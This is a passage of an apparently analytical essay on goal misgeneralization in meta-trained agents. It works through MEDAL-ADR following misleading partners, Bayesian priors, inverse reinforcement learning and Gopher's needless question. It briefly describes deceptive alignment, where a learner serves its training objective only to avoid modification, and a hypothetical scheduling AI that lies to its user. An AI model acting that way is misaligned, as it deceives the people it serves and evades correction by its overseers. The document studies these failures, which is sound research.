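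The original experiments had already included some misleading partners. In one episode, the bot showed an incorrect route for the first half and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. A goal of staying close to the partner therefore can't fully explain the agent's behavior. A goal of reproducing the partner's route fits better, although Bhoopchand and colleagues did not establish whether the agent remembers a path through space or an order of spheres.

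In another episode, the bot showed a correct route for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent switched with it. This result deserves more attention because by then the agent had already travelled the correct route and collected the rewards. It only needed to keep following the correct route, as it did in other episodes when the bot left.

### What the agent does alone

Without a partner, the agent cannot copy one or wrongly trust one. Rewards and penalties are its only evidence about the order, so its performance is direct evidence of whether it can adapt to them. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that MEDAL-ADR cannot solve the task in this condition.

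They illustrate this with a plot of one episode, but their main measure also contains information about how the agent does alone. The measure, called the cultural transmission score, is

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E

where E is the expert's score and the other terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout (A_full), present for the first half (A_half) and absent (A_solo). An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing would have A_full = E, A_half = E/2 and A_solo = 0, which gives 0.75. One that also remembers perfectly gets 1. An agent that finds the order by itself gets about 0, however many points it earns, because the expert makes no difference to it.

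The formula can be rearranged to give

A_solo / E = (A_full + A_half) / (2E) − CT

If the agent doesn't outscore the expert, the first term on the right is at most 1, so A_solo / E is at most 1 − CT. During MEDAL-ADR's training, CT stayed between 0.75 and 0.85, so on average the agent alone earned at most 15 to 25 per cent of what the expert earned. In new four-sphere worlds with recorded human partners, CT reached 0.85, which also gives a limit of 15 per cent. The limit would be looser if the agent sometimes did better than its partner, but these figures support what the single plotted episode suggests.

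The training figures also show that the agent already did badly without its partner in the same range of worlds it was learning in, so the weakness did not come from distribution shift.

A sister agent called MEDAL learned the missing skill with the same memory and auxiliary loss, so the design does not rule it out. MEDAL trained in a small, empty world with four spheres, where the difficulty stayed fixed. It first learned to follow the bot, and then to remember the route. With further training, it learned to test possible orders for itself and settle on the right one. CT then fell towards zero while its score kept rising. It also beat the expert, which wasted time by going through the centre of each sphere when touching the edge was enough.

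Bhoopchand and colleagues kept MEDAL-ADR from reaching this stage. They wanted to study imitation, so they made the worlds harder as the agent improved, which was meant to ensure that learning from the partner would always work better than working alone. MEDAL-ADR's dependence on its partner therefore comes from how they chose its training tasks.

Failure alone does not fully prove that the skill is missing, because an agent whose only goal was to follow might do nothing useful without a partner even if it knew how to search. But MEDAL-ADR keeps entering spheres, sometimes the same one twice, and Bhoopchand and colleagues describe it as trying to solve the task independently after the bot has gone. That looks more like searching badly than like having no reason to search.

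One unit in the agent's memory, the "goal neuron", becomes active whenever the agent enters a sphere. When the agent is alone, the unit is less active if the sphere brings a penalty or if the agent has just been there. Penalties don't have this effect when a partner is present. So some information about penalties reaches the memory, but the partner's presence seems to override it. This evidence comes from one unit in a few plotted episodes, and it doesn't show that the network can use the information to choose its next sphere.

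### Three explanations of the same behaviour

The agent's behaviour with an anti-expert has at least three possible explanations:

- **Preference.** The agent aims to copy its partner. It could find the correct order but doesn't pursue it.
- **Missing skill.** The agent cannot use penalties to work out what to do, so it falls back on the one method it has.
- **Misplaced trust.** The agent aims for reward, but it never learned that a partner can be wrong.

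The preference explanation is the closest to what DeepMind's researchers have said. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) write that the agent competently pursues the goal of following its partner even though it can observe the negative reward. The missing-skill explanation is this report's own alternative. The idea of misplaced trust develops a remark by Bhoopchand and colleagues. They also call the behaviour objective misgeneralization, but find it unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts. The agent trained with such partners for more than 300 hours at about 4 million steps an hour, equivalent to over 600,000 episodes.

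The two definitions treat these explanations differently.

| Explanation | Langosco and colleagues' definition | Shah and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Missing skill | Goal misgeneralization | Capability failure, unless light tuning would supply the skill |
| Misplaced trust | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization only if the agent could find the order once it stopped trusting the partner |

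The entries for Langosco and colleagues' definition are all the same because the definition is applied to the recorded behaviour, which is the same in all three cases. These entries assume lists on which "reproduce the partner's route" predicts best. Other lists could change the verdict, but only for all three explanations together, so we can't use the calculation to tell whether the agent lacks a skill.

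Shah and colleagues' definition can separate the explanations in principle, because it requires that the agent be capable of the intended task. But the capabilities they list for this agent are moving through the environment and imitating another agent. They don't list finding the order from rewards, which an agent partnered with an anti-expert must do to complete the intended task. They note that the agent could in principle realize its mistake, because it receives its rewards as observations. This shows that the agent had the information it needed, but doesn't show that it could use it.

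MEDAL's progress from following to experimenting gives some reason to think that light tuning might supply the skill. An agent trained from scratch with no partner never learned the task, but learned to avoid the spheres and scored zero. Learning to follow seems to have been a necessary step towards learning to search.

This creates an odd result for a test that compares tuning with learning from scratch. If learning from scratch never succeeds, almost any successful tuning is quick by comparison. MEDAL-ADR could then count as capable of finding the order before it had ever done so, because it would be a good starting point for learning how. For a meta-learner, a test of capability needs to distinguish a skill that tuning brings out from one that tuning adds. The work on Codex made this distinction, which a comparison of training times misses.

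The episode in which the bot switched from a correct route to an incorrect one is stronger evidence for goal misgeneralization than the anti-expert test. The agent had just followed the correct route, so an inability to search for the order can't explain its failure. In other episodes, it repeated such a route without help once the bot had left. Together, these facts show without any tuning that the agent had the abilities the intended task required.

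A broader version of the missing-skill explanation could still predict the switch. Perhaps the agent can't use penalties even to choose between two routes it already knows. Misplaced trust would also predict the switch, because an agent that had learned to treat its partner as always right would take a new route as evidence about the correct order. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to vary the partner, the penalties and the agent's earlier experience separately, and to explain how a false belief differs from a wrong goal.

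### Which skill survived, and was it there before?

For a meta-learner, the definitions need two additions. A diagnosis should say which skill the agent kept, including what kind of evidence it can adapt to, and whether the agent ever showed that skill under training conditions. For MEDAL-ADR, the results so far look like this:

| Skill | Under training conditions | With flipped observations | With an anti-expert |
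|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through the world | Shown | Lost | Kept |
| Learning a route from a partner | Shown | Could not be observed | Kept |
| Finding the order from rewards | Little or no sign | Could not be observed | Not shown |

The bottom row fits neither of the usual labels. There is little sign that the agent had this ability in training, so we can't say that the ability failed to carry over. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization would require that MEDAL-ADR could find the order with an anti-expert beside it, and nobody has shown that it could. It is more accurate to say that the agent kept its skill at moving and copying but needed another skill, which its training had given it no reason to acquire.

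The goal description is still useful because "It will reproduce the route its partner shows" correctly predicts what the agent does with a good partner, with a bad one, and after either has left.

The additions matter more when we try to repair the agent. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training it with varied partners, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that it learns whom to copy and when to explore for itself. This may well work, but it would change several things at once. The agent would practice searching and learn that partners can be wrong, and copying would no longer be the best-rewarded policy. If its score improved, we could not tell from the score which of these the original agent had lacked.

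The same failure would also mean something different in MEDAL, which did learn to find the order on its own. If MEDAL followed an anti-expert into repeated penalties in the small world where it had learned to search, we would have to ask why it didn't use a skill it had already acquired.

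## Mistaken beliefs as a third explanation

If MEDAL-ADR follows a misleading partner because of misplaced trust, the usual contrast between capability and goal failures doesn't fit its behavior well. An agent could aim for reward, draw sound conclusions from what it observes, and still fail because training gave it a wrong prior. A "belief" here is a probability that accounts for how the agent weighs evidence, whether or not the agent stores it as a number.

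### Why meta-training gives a learner a prior

Meta-training adjusts a network to raise its average score over tasks drawn from a task distribution. A Bayesian decision-maker starts with a probability for each possible task, called its prior, updates it as evidence comes in, and picks the actions with the best expected result. If its prior matches the task distribution, it gets the highest possible average score. A perfectly trained network would therefore behave like a Bayesian with that prior.

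Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) checked whether real networks come close to this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They chose 14 tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. In ten, a recurrent network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as flips of a coin with unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks per task. They compared predictions step by step and bandit play by the rewards earned, since several policies can be equally good. On both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the calculated optimum.

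Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the trained networks and the optimal agents. They trained small extra networks to translate the memory state of one agent into that of the other, then checked whether the translated state still produced the right outputs. Translation from the trained network to the optimal agent worked well, but the reverse was sometimes inaccurate. They suspect that the trained networks store more information than they need. For example, a network may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states, while an optimal coin predictor treats them as the same because it only has to track how many heads and tails it has seen.

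The tasks were simple, and the comparison used the same task distributions as training. Mikulik and colleagues caution that the result depends on whether the network can represent the optimal policy and whether training finds it. The second condition was not met in Duan and colleagues' 50-armed bandit, where reinforcement learning did not find a strategy that the network could represent.

A network's effective prior can also differ from the distribution of tasks it was trained on. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) discusses a finding that networks trained on sufficiently diverse tasks behave as if they had a much broader prior, which lets them adapt to tasks outside the training distribution. So we can't assume a learner gives zero probability to everything absent from its training.

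Not every failure under distribution shift comes from a wrong prior. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) used a version of the Tiger problem, in which an agent gets unreliable clues about which of two doors hides a tiger. The clues were 70 per cent accurate in training and 80 per cent accurate in the test. In the test, an RL² agent scored an average of −25.56, while an agent with added prediction modules averaged −15.94, which was close to optimal. Both agents had trained on the same clues, so a mistaken belief about the clues' accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The RL² agent had probably learned a worse way of tracking the evidence.

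*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) provides a cleaner example of a wrong prior. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to make predictions from worked examples and, in half the prompts, a description of the task. Some descriptions were irrelevant, and nothing in a description showed whether it was relevant. When descriptions were as reliable in the test as in training, the networks used them almost optimally.

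Networks trained with 90 per cent of descriptions relevant gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, and still did so in a test where every description was relevant and the right weight was 1. As a result, they got only 60 per cent of the benefit an ideal predictor would have, measured by how many worked examples a description was worth. Nothing suggests that these networks had a different aim, and their inference was close to ideal when descriptions were as reliable in the test as in training.

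### A guide that is almost never wrong

In an invented game, a learner either follows a guide or leaves at each step. One guide in 1,000 was misleading in training, so the learner's prior probability that a guide is misleading is 0.001. Following brings a penalty with probability 0.1 if the guide is reliable and 0.9 if it is misleading. On average, including penalties, a step of following is worth +1 with a reliable guide and −1 with a misleading one, and leaving is worth 0. The learner looks only one step ahead, so it leaves once it thinks the guide is more likely to be misleading than reliable.

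A penalty is nine times as likely with a misleading guide, so each one multiplies the odds by 9. After k penalties in a row, the odds that the guide is misleading are

odds = p / (1 − p) × 9^k

where p is the prior. With p = 0.001, the odds after three penalties are 729/999, which is still below 1. After four they are 6,561/999, or about 6.6, and the learner leaves.

| Penalties in a row | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in 1,000,000 | Prior of 0 |
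|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.87 (leaves) | 0.007 | 0 |
| 6 | – | 0.35 | 0 |
| 7 | – | 0.83 (leaves) | 0 |

A learner with a prior of one in a million leaves after seven penalties, and one with a prior of one in a billion would leave after ten. Evidence can overcome even a very small prior fairly quickly, but a learner with a prior of zero never leaves, because zero multiplied by any power of 9 is still zero.

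If evidence worked this way for MEDAL-ADR, 20 penalties in a row would overturn any prior above about one in 10^19. An agent that kept following through all 20 would have either a prior of practically zero or some other fault.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) sets up a similar choice in short text puzzles. A key normally opens a chest, but the rule may have changed, and even under the normal rule the key fails at random 20 per cent of the time. An ideal player switches to another tool once the probability of a changed rule passes about 0.44, which takes two failures in the paper's example. The researchers generated the whole training corpus, 9 million games played by a scripted Bayesian player, so they know what prior the data support.

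If the key always fails under a changed rule, each failure multiplies the odds that the rule has changed by 5. A player who thought that rules changed only once in a thousand games would then try the key five times. The player would be reasoning correctly from a prior that suited a different set of games, though an observer might call this stubbornness.

Suppose another learner in the guide game values following for its own sake. Each step with the guide is worth +1 to it, whatever penalties it receives, so it never leaves. After any sequence of penalties, it behaves exactly like the learner with a prior of zero. An observer who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely would still think so after a thousand penalties.

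Less extreme learners can match each other too. All three learners below leave after seven penalties in the original game:

| What is wrong | Prior that the guide is misleading | Effect of a penalty on the odds | Extra value placed on following | Leaves after | Leaves after, with higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 1 in 1,000,000 | × 9 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Inference | 1 in 1,000 | × 3 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
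| Aim | 1 in 1,000 | × 9 | 0.998 | 7 | 3 |

The learner with weak inference gives evidence half its proper weight, because 3 is the square root of 9. The learner with a different aim gets 0.998 for following the guide, on top of any reward, so it stops following it only when it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the guide is misleading.

The three learners also behave the same way when some steps bring no penalty. A penalty-free step lowers the odds by the same factor that a penalty raises them, so each learner leaves when penalties outnumber penalty-free steps by seven. In this game, an observer can infer the combined effect of belief, ability and aim from behaviour, but not how much each contributes.

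### How much behaviour can reveal

Researchers have studied this ambiguity most closely in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability arises because different reward functions can lead to the same choices in every environment. For example, doubling every reward or adding 5 to each doesn't change the agent's choices. Experimental unidentifiability arises because reward functions that would lead to different choices elsewhere can lead to the same choices in the particular environment where the agent is observed.

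They illustrate the second kind with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also care a little about square y, which lies on a shortest path. New walls can force it to choose between x and y. If it goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, the observer learns that the agent values y and roughly how much.

With complete control over the environment, Amin and Singh can remove experimental unidentifiability almost entirely. They first offer the agent choices between pairs of states, testing many pairs at once and halving the list of candidates each time, until they find its favourite and least favourite states. For every other state, they then offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the favourite and least favourite states. They adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives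 the state's value. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 experiments would be enough.

Changing the environment also separates the three learners in the guide game. In the last column of the table, the penalty for following a misleading guide is 9 instead of 1, and the learners know this. They now leave after six, five and three penalties, respectively.

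But this works only because the table lists every candidate in advance. Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally, so they only have to infer its reward function. If an agent misjudges the odds of a gamble, its choices will imply the wrong value for a state, and the method will treat the error as part of the agent's preferences.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It describes an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything else that affects the agent's choices, including its biases, false beliefs and limited foresight. The observer knows the whole policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every state, and wants to find the pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

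They prove that every possible reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply ignore the reward function and output π. They also give three trivial pairs that fit any policy:

- A planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere.
- A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
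- A planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

Reversing both parts of any other pair also leaves the policy unchanged. In the guide game, we could say the learner wants to lose points and is extremely bad at it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out such explanations, even though we would normally reject them as needlessly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce π, and the trivial pairs contain hardly anything more. A reversed pair is about as complex as the original. A sensible account of a person's aims and mistakes is longer, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

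The argument that sensible accounts are longer is qualitative. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account had the shortest code. Still, the results show that an observer needs some assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and infer that people must share some of them because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The weights in Langosco and colleagues' agent-and-device calculation play a similar role.

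Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent whose aim the observer knows and which chooses optimally given its beliefs. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. Even then, its behaviour in a new environment can be impossible to predict.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how each treatment goes together with blood pressure and recovery in its training population. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is held at a particular level by a second drug. The table gives the chance of a good outcome under two models of the world that fit the training data equally well:

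| | In training | With blood pressure fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, treatment 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Model 1, treatment 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Model 2, treatment 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Model 2, treatment 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

An AI with either model prefers treatment 1 in training, but an AI with model 2 switches to treatment 0 when blood pressure is fixed. The models can differ because patients' hidden characteristics affect both their blood pressure and their recovery. Only 40 per cent of the training population had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and the data don't show how the others would respond if the drug gave them that blood pressure.

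Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision in such cases. Ruling one out tends to be easier when the new value was common in training, and observing the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities further. If the AI learns only that something about a variable has changed, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

Uncertainty about the AI's aim makes prediction even harder. Bellot and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the difference between the outcomes that the AI expects from treatments 1 and 0, which can range from −1 to 1. When the observer knows the AI's aim, the limit is −0.4. If the AI pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the patient does well, the limit falls to −0.64. With no known link between proxy and aim, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

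### Using more than behaviour

In practice, people often know more about a system than how it behaves. A commenter under Mikulik's note, apparently the researcher Lawrence Chan, made this point in reply to someone who took Armstrong and Mindermann to have shown that a policy can't be divided into a planner and a reward function. The commenter said they had shown only that the division requires further assumptions, and that fine-tuning a system or changing its prompt often provides the missing information.

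The reply is convincing for Chan's own case, robots that plan by search, but it helps less with learned agents, whose aims nobody wrote down. *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) gives toy examples of the robot case.

Fine-tuning alone wouldn't show what was wrong with the two learners that never leave the guide. Suppose researchers briefly train both on games with misleading guides, and both start leaving. One may have acquired a better prior, while the other may have stopped valuing the guide. The result would show only that light training can produce the intended behaviour, which is what Shah and colleagues require for capability.

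Researchers choose a meta-learner's task distribution, so they can calculate the prior a well-trained Bayesian would have, which they can't do for people. The results of Mikulik and colleagues give some reason to expect a similar prior in the network, at least on simple tasks. If one guide in 1,000 was misleading in training, a learner that stops following its guide after four penalties is behaving as expected. If it is still following after 20, its training data can't justify its trust, and weak inference or a different aim becomes more likely.

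This check is much less useful when training contained no misleading guides. The learner might then assign them a prior probability of zero, or diverse training might have given it a broader prior that includes them, and we can't determine which from the task distribution alone. MEDAL-ADR is close to this situation because it trained only with near-perfect experts.

### Capability, goal or neither?

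There are good reasons to treat a wrong prior as a capability failure. Armstrong and Mindermann place false beliefs in the planner, along with every other limitation. A meta-learner also adapts well largely because of its prior. Wang and colleagues' agents that had trained on linked bandit arms did worse on independent ones, plausibly because they still acted as if the arms were linked. If that doesn't count as a failure of adaptation skill, few failures of meta-learners on bandits would.

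Ngo and colleagues offer some support for this view. They consider a policy that plans using a transition model, which predicts the outcomes of its actions, and a reward model, which evaluates those outcomes. A better transition model would probably reduce capability failures, but it could make goal failures worse if the reward model is biased, because the policy would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A false belief about the world seems to belong in the transition model.

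But either model could encode trust in a guide. A network might predict that the guide leads to the right place, or it might simply assign a high value to being near the guide. If every guide in training is reliable, both earn the same reward, so the reward does not determine which one the network learns.

Both definitions of goal misgeneralization can also cover a failure caused by a prior of zero, just as they can cover MEDAL-ADR's possible misplaced trust. The learner would then count as having misgeneralized its goal, although its goal was always reward.

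I would not count a wrong prior as a capability failure or a goal failure as long as evidence can still change it. The learner with a prior of one in a million takes three more penalties than it should, and then does what its designers wanted. A longer test would reveal this change, and a clearer warning about the guide might correct the learner's belief sooner.

When the prior is zero, we can better predict the learner's behaviour within an episode by treating following as its goal, but this isn't evidence that the learner values following for its own sake.

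What a prompt can do also depends on whether a prior is very small or zero. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) analyses when a prompt can make a trained network behave optimally on a chosen task. A prompt may work if training gave that task some probability, but may fail if the task is truly new. A coin whose bias never came up in training doesn't count as new if the training biases came from the whole range. A learner with a prior of zero for misleading guides could therefore fail a capability test based on prompting and pass one based on fine-tuning, even though only its belief is wrong.

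A Bayes-optimal agent treats an unfamiliar situation as if the relevant probabilities were known. To make agents more cautious about their priors, *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang et al., 2022) proposes training several models, whose predictions will tend to disagree in new situations, and letting the agent learn how to respond to the disagreement.

In the guide game, a cautious learner could use models with priors of one in 1,000, one in a million and zero, and act on the most pessimistic one. It would leave after four penalties. But if all the models had a prior of zero, they would agree and the learner would never leave.

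To establish a goal failure, we would need evidence that the learner has the right belief and still acts against the intended aim. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an AI system learns to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually meets friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, the system knows that she prefers video calls, but it keeps booking restaurants and tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. A mistaken belief about her preferences can't explain this, because Shah and colleagues stipulate that the system knows them. For an agent that follows a misleading guide, the equivalent evidence would be that it expects the guide to lead it to penalties and follows anyway.

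## When the learner infers its objective from context

Many meta-learners have to infer their current objective from evidence during the task. If a learner infers the wrong objective, it has a mistaken belief and a wrong goal at the same time. An agent that expects penalties and follows its guide anyway seems to have the wrong goal, but that conclusion holds only if we can separate the agent's goals from its beliefs.

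### Three sources of an objective

In the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern describes a game with two arms, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left arm every time. If the experimenters stop training and swap the arms, it keeps pulling left. A network that has a memory and receives its past rewards would pull the wrong arm perhaps five times and then switch, even with its weights frozen. If training also includes an input that shows which arm gives the reward, the network can switch without losing once.

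These networks illustrate three arrangements. An objective can be fixed in the weights, the weights can contain a standing aim to increase whatever the reward input reports, or the learner can infer its objective from cues, demonstrations or instructions. (The first network really has a fixed action. An agent with a fixed objective would find its way to the left arm from any starting point.)

Suppose the experimenters swap the arms, leave the reward input accurate and forget to update the cue:

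| Arrangement | What sets the current target | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | Training | Stays with the left arm |
| Reward tracking | The reward input | Moves to the right arm after some losses |
| Objective inferred from the cue | The cue | Stays with the left arm |

The first and third agents behave identically here, but updating the cue would correct only the third. The first agent's weights specify the target itself, while the weights of the other two specify a way of finding it.

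### Internalization and modelling

Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction for mesa-optimizers. Under internalization, training adjusts the learner's own objective until it matches the base objective. Under modelling, information about the base objective becomes part of the learner's model of the world, and can come from its inputs while it runs. They add in a footnote that training can also put this information into the weights without making it part of the learner's objective, where it might, for example, serve as a prior over tasks.

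A learner that models the base objective may pursue it for its own sake or only as a means to another goal. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the first case corrigible alignment. Training makes the learner's objective "point to" its model of the base objective, so the learner pursues whatever it believes the base objective to be. In the second case, deceptive alignment, the learner has a different objective and serves the modelled one only to keep training from changing its own. This requires a learner that cares about what happens after its weights are updated, knows that training is selecting it for a certain objective, and expects the threat of modification to end.

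Hubinger and colleagues saw advantages in both internalizing an objective and modeling it. Internalization saves time during the task because the learner doesn't have to work out what to pursue. They imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes and must reason that a stubbed toe would slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than caring about pain directly. But a learner that models its objective can take some of the details from its surroundings, so its weights have to store less.

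Meta-training on tasks with different objectives changes this balance. When the target changes from one episode to the next, no single fixed target will do well, so the learner has to infer the current one from its inputs. It can internalize a rule for making that inference rather than a fixed target.

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger proposed changing the reward that an agent observes to test whether training writes the goal into the agent's parameters or makes its objective refer to something in its world model. He drew this distinction in reply to an objection that goals are always represented internally and always refer to things outside the agent.

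The idea of pointing helps with diagnosis because it separates two errors. A learner may point to what its designers want but be wrong about what that is, or it may know what they want and point to something else.

### Is reward the aim or the evidence?

A learner that tracks reward takes its objective from its reward input. Researchers disagree about how often training produces such learners. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that we should not expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that mainly value reward itself. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets lots of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would qualify if it chose the reward signal over the pizza. A later note limits this argument to model-free policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm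 adjusts a policy directly without learning a model of the environment.

Gwern replied that this restriction doesn't resolve the question, because meta-learning can lead a model-free outer loop to produce an inner loop that models its environment and acts to increase reward. The network with a memory appears to be an example. A trained network therefore doesn't necessarily share the properties of the algorithm that trained it.

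Gwern is right about that, but the swapped arms don't show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The task is to pull the rewarded arm, so the network never has to choose between doing the task and getting the reward. It might value reward, or it might aim to pull the correct arm and use rewards as evidence of which arm is correct. Either aim would lead it to switch arms after the same number of losses.

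A standing aim to increase reward can also take several forms. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes agents that care about reward over the whole episode from agents that care only about the return from their current action. If an RL² agent came to care only about the current episode, it would explore too little, and this would look like a weak ability to adapt even if the agent read every reward correctly.

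### One misreading and its labels

In an invented game, a learner sorts 20 parcels into two bins by a rule that varies between episodes. Under the colour rule, red parcels go left and blue ones right. Under the size rule, large parcels go left and small ones right. The learner receives no rewards while it sorts, and its only evidence of the rule is three demonstrations by a person who uses the wrong bin one time in ten.

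The person puts a large red parcel on the left and a small blue one on the right, which fits both the colour rule and the size rule. Then the person puts a small red parcel on the right, which is nine times as likely under the size rule as under the colour rule (0.9 against 0.1). But 95 per cent of training episodes used the colour rule, so the odds in favour of colour started at 19 to 1 and are still about 2.1 to 1 (19/9). The learner therefore sorts all 20 parcels by colour without error, although the person wanted them sorted by size.

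We could call this a capability failure. Training rewarded the learner for applying whatever rule the demonstrations indicated, and it is still trying to do that. It failed to work out what the task required, which is what adaptation skill is for. More evidence would fix the problem. After one more small red parcel on the right, the odds fall to 19/81 and the learner switches to size. But the label suggests incompetence, and an ideal reasoner with the same training would have made the same choice, so the learner hasn't lost any skill.

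There is also a good case for calling it a goal failure. "Sort by colour" predicts all 20 moves, and a more skilful sorter following that rule would put more parcels in the wrong bin. It counts as a goal failure under Langosco and colleagues' definition if the colour rule is on the list of objectives and the resulting score is low. It also counts under Shah and colleagues' definition, since adding a demonstration to the prompt is a quick way to get the learner to sort by size. Shah and colleagues also classed the flight-booking assistant as a goal failure, because it correctly maximized weights that it had wrongly inferred from Alice's choices. But the learner stops sorting by colour when given the extra demonstration, which we would not expect if that were its lasting goal.

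Another option is to label the standing aim, the inference about the current objective, and the execution separately. The table applies these labels to four versions of the learner.

| What happens | Standing aim to apply the demonstrated rule | Inference about the rule | Sorting | Does another demonstration help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It misjudges the demonstrations | Intact | Wrong | Intact | Yes |
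| Its weights specify colour, whatever the demonstrations | Absent | Not used | Intact | No |
| It knows the rule is size but prefers colour | Absent | Correct | Intact | No |
| It tries to sort by size but drops parcels | Intact | Correct | Failed | No |

The first three learners make the same 20 moves. If we gave each system only one label, we would have to treat these three alike or decide which level matters most. Labeling each level separately also lets us see what to repair: the demonstrations or the prior for the first learner, the aim for the next two, and the motor skill for the last.

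Another demonstration distinguishes the learner that misjudged the rule from the two that will always sort by colour. To tell those two apart, researchers would also need evidence that one of them knows the rule, such as correct answers when it is rewarded for naming the rule instead of sorting.

The levels may also not correspond to separate parts of the network. Gwern calls the boundary around each level a "leaky" abstraction. Once a network has learned to infer which arm gives rewards, training could replace the inference with a shortcut that repeats the last choice while past rewards total more than five and otherwise switches arms. The network could behave much the same without containing anything we would naturally call a belief about the arms. The labels can then still describe which changes to the situation correct the behaviour, but not the mechanism that produces it.

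### "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues found a puzzling example in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt describing a computer system that evaluates simple expressions, asking for the values of any unknown variables before it answers. Ten worked examples followed, each with exactly two unknowns. For an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6, the computer asks for *j*, then for *o*, and then answers.

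Researchers tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number, and measured how likely it was to continue with a question or an answer. It behaved as intended with one or three unknowns. With none, it asked a needless question. For example, given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it answered 8.

They describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. Other descriptions are possible, and they predict different numbers of questions:

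| Description | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only for what is missing (intended) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ask at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Copy the two questions in the examples | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Copy the opening question, then ask for what is missing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Treat numbers as unknowns too | One per term | One per term | One per term | One per term |

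Gopher adjusted the number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, so it wasn't simply copying whole examples. It asked about the 6 but not the 2, so it also wasn't consistently treating numbers as "unknown variables". The two remaining explanations, a goal of asking at least once and a habit of opening with a question, predict the same number of questions in every column.

The habit is easier to explain. Gopher was trained to predict text, and in all ten examples the computer's first reply was a question. With no other information, the estimate we used for the bandit arms gives a (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92 per cent, chance that the next first reply would be a question. The description at the top of the prompt is evidence against asking a question, but no example shows what to do when nothing is missing. Gopher may have given the examples too much weight, which would be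 an error in inferring the task.

A later experiment shows that copying patterns can look like a change of goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) filled an agent's context with examples of the agent answering messages with meaningless text. The more examples there were, the further the agent drifted from its assigned goal. An agent that only copied the meaningless text would never call the tools it needed, so it would get the highest possible score for goal drift. Such a score can't show that the agent has adopted a new goal, because meaningless text serves no goal.

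Varying the number of examples in the same way would help explain Gopher's needless question. If the question became less common with two examples than with ten, copying would be a more plausible explanation. Adding a single example with no unknowns would be less informative, because it could correct a habit, a misread instruction or an inferred goal equally well.

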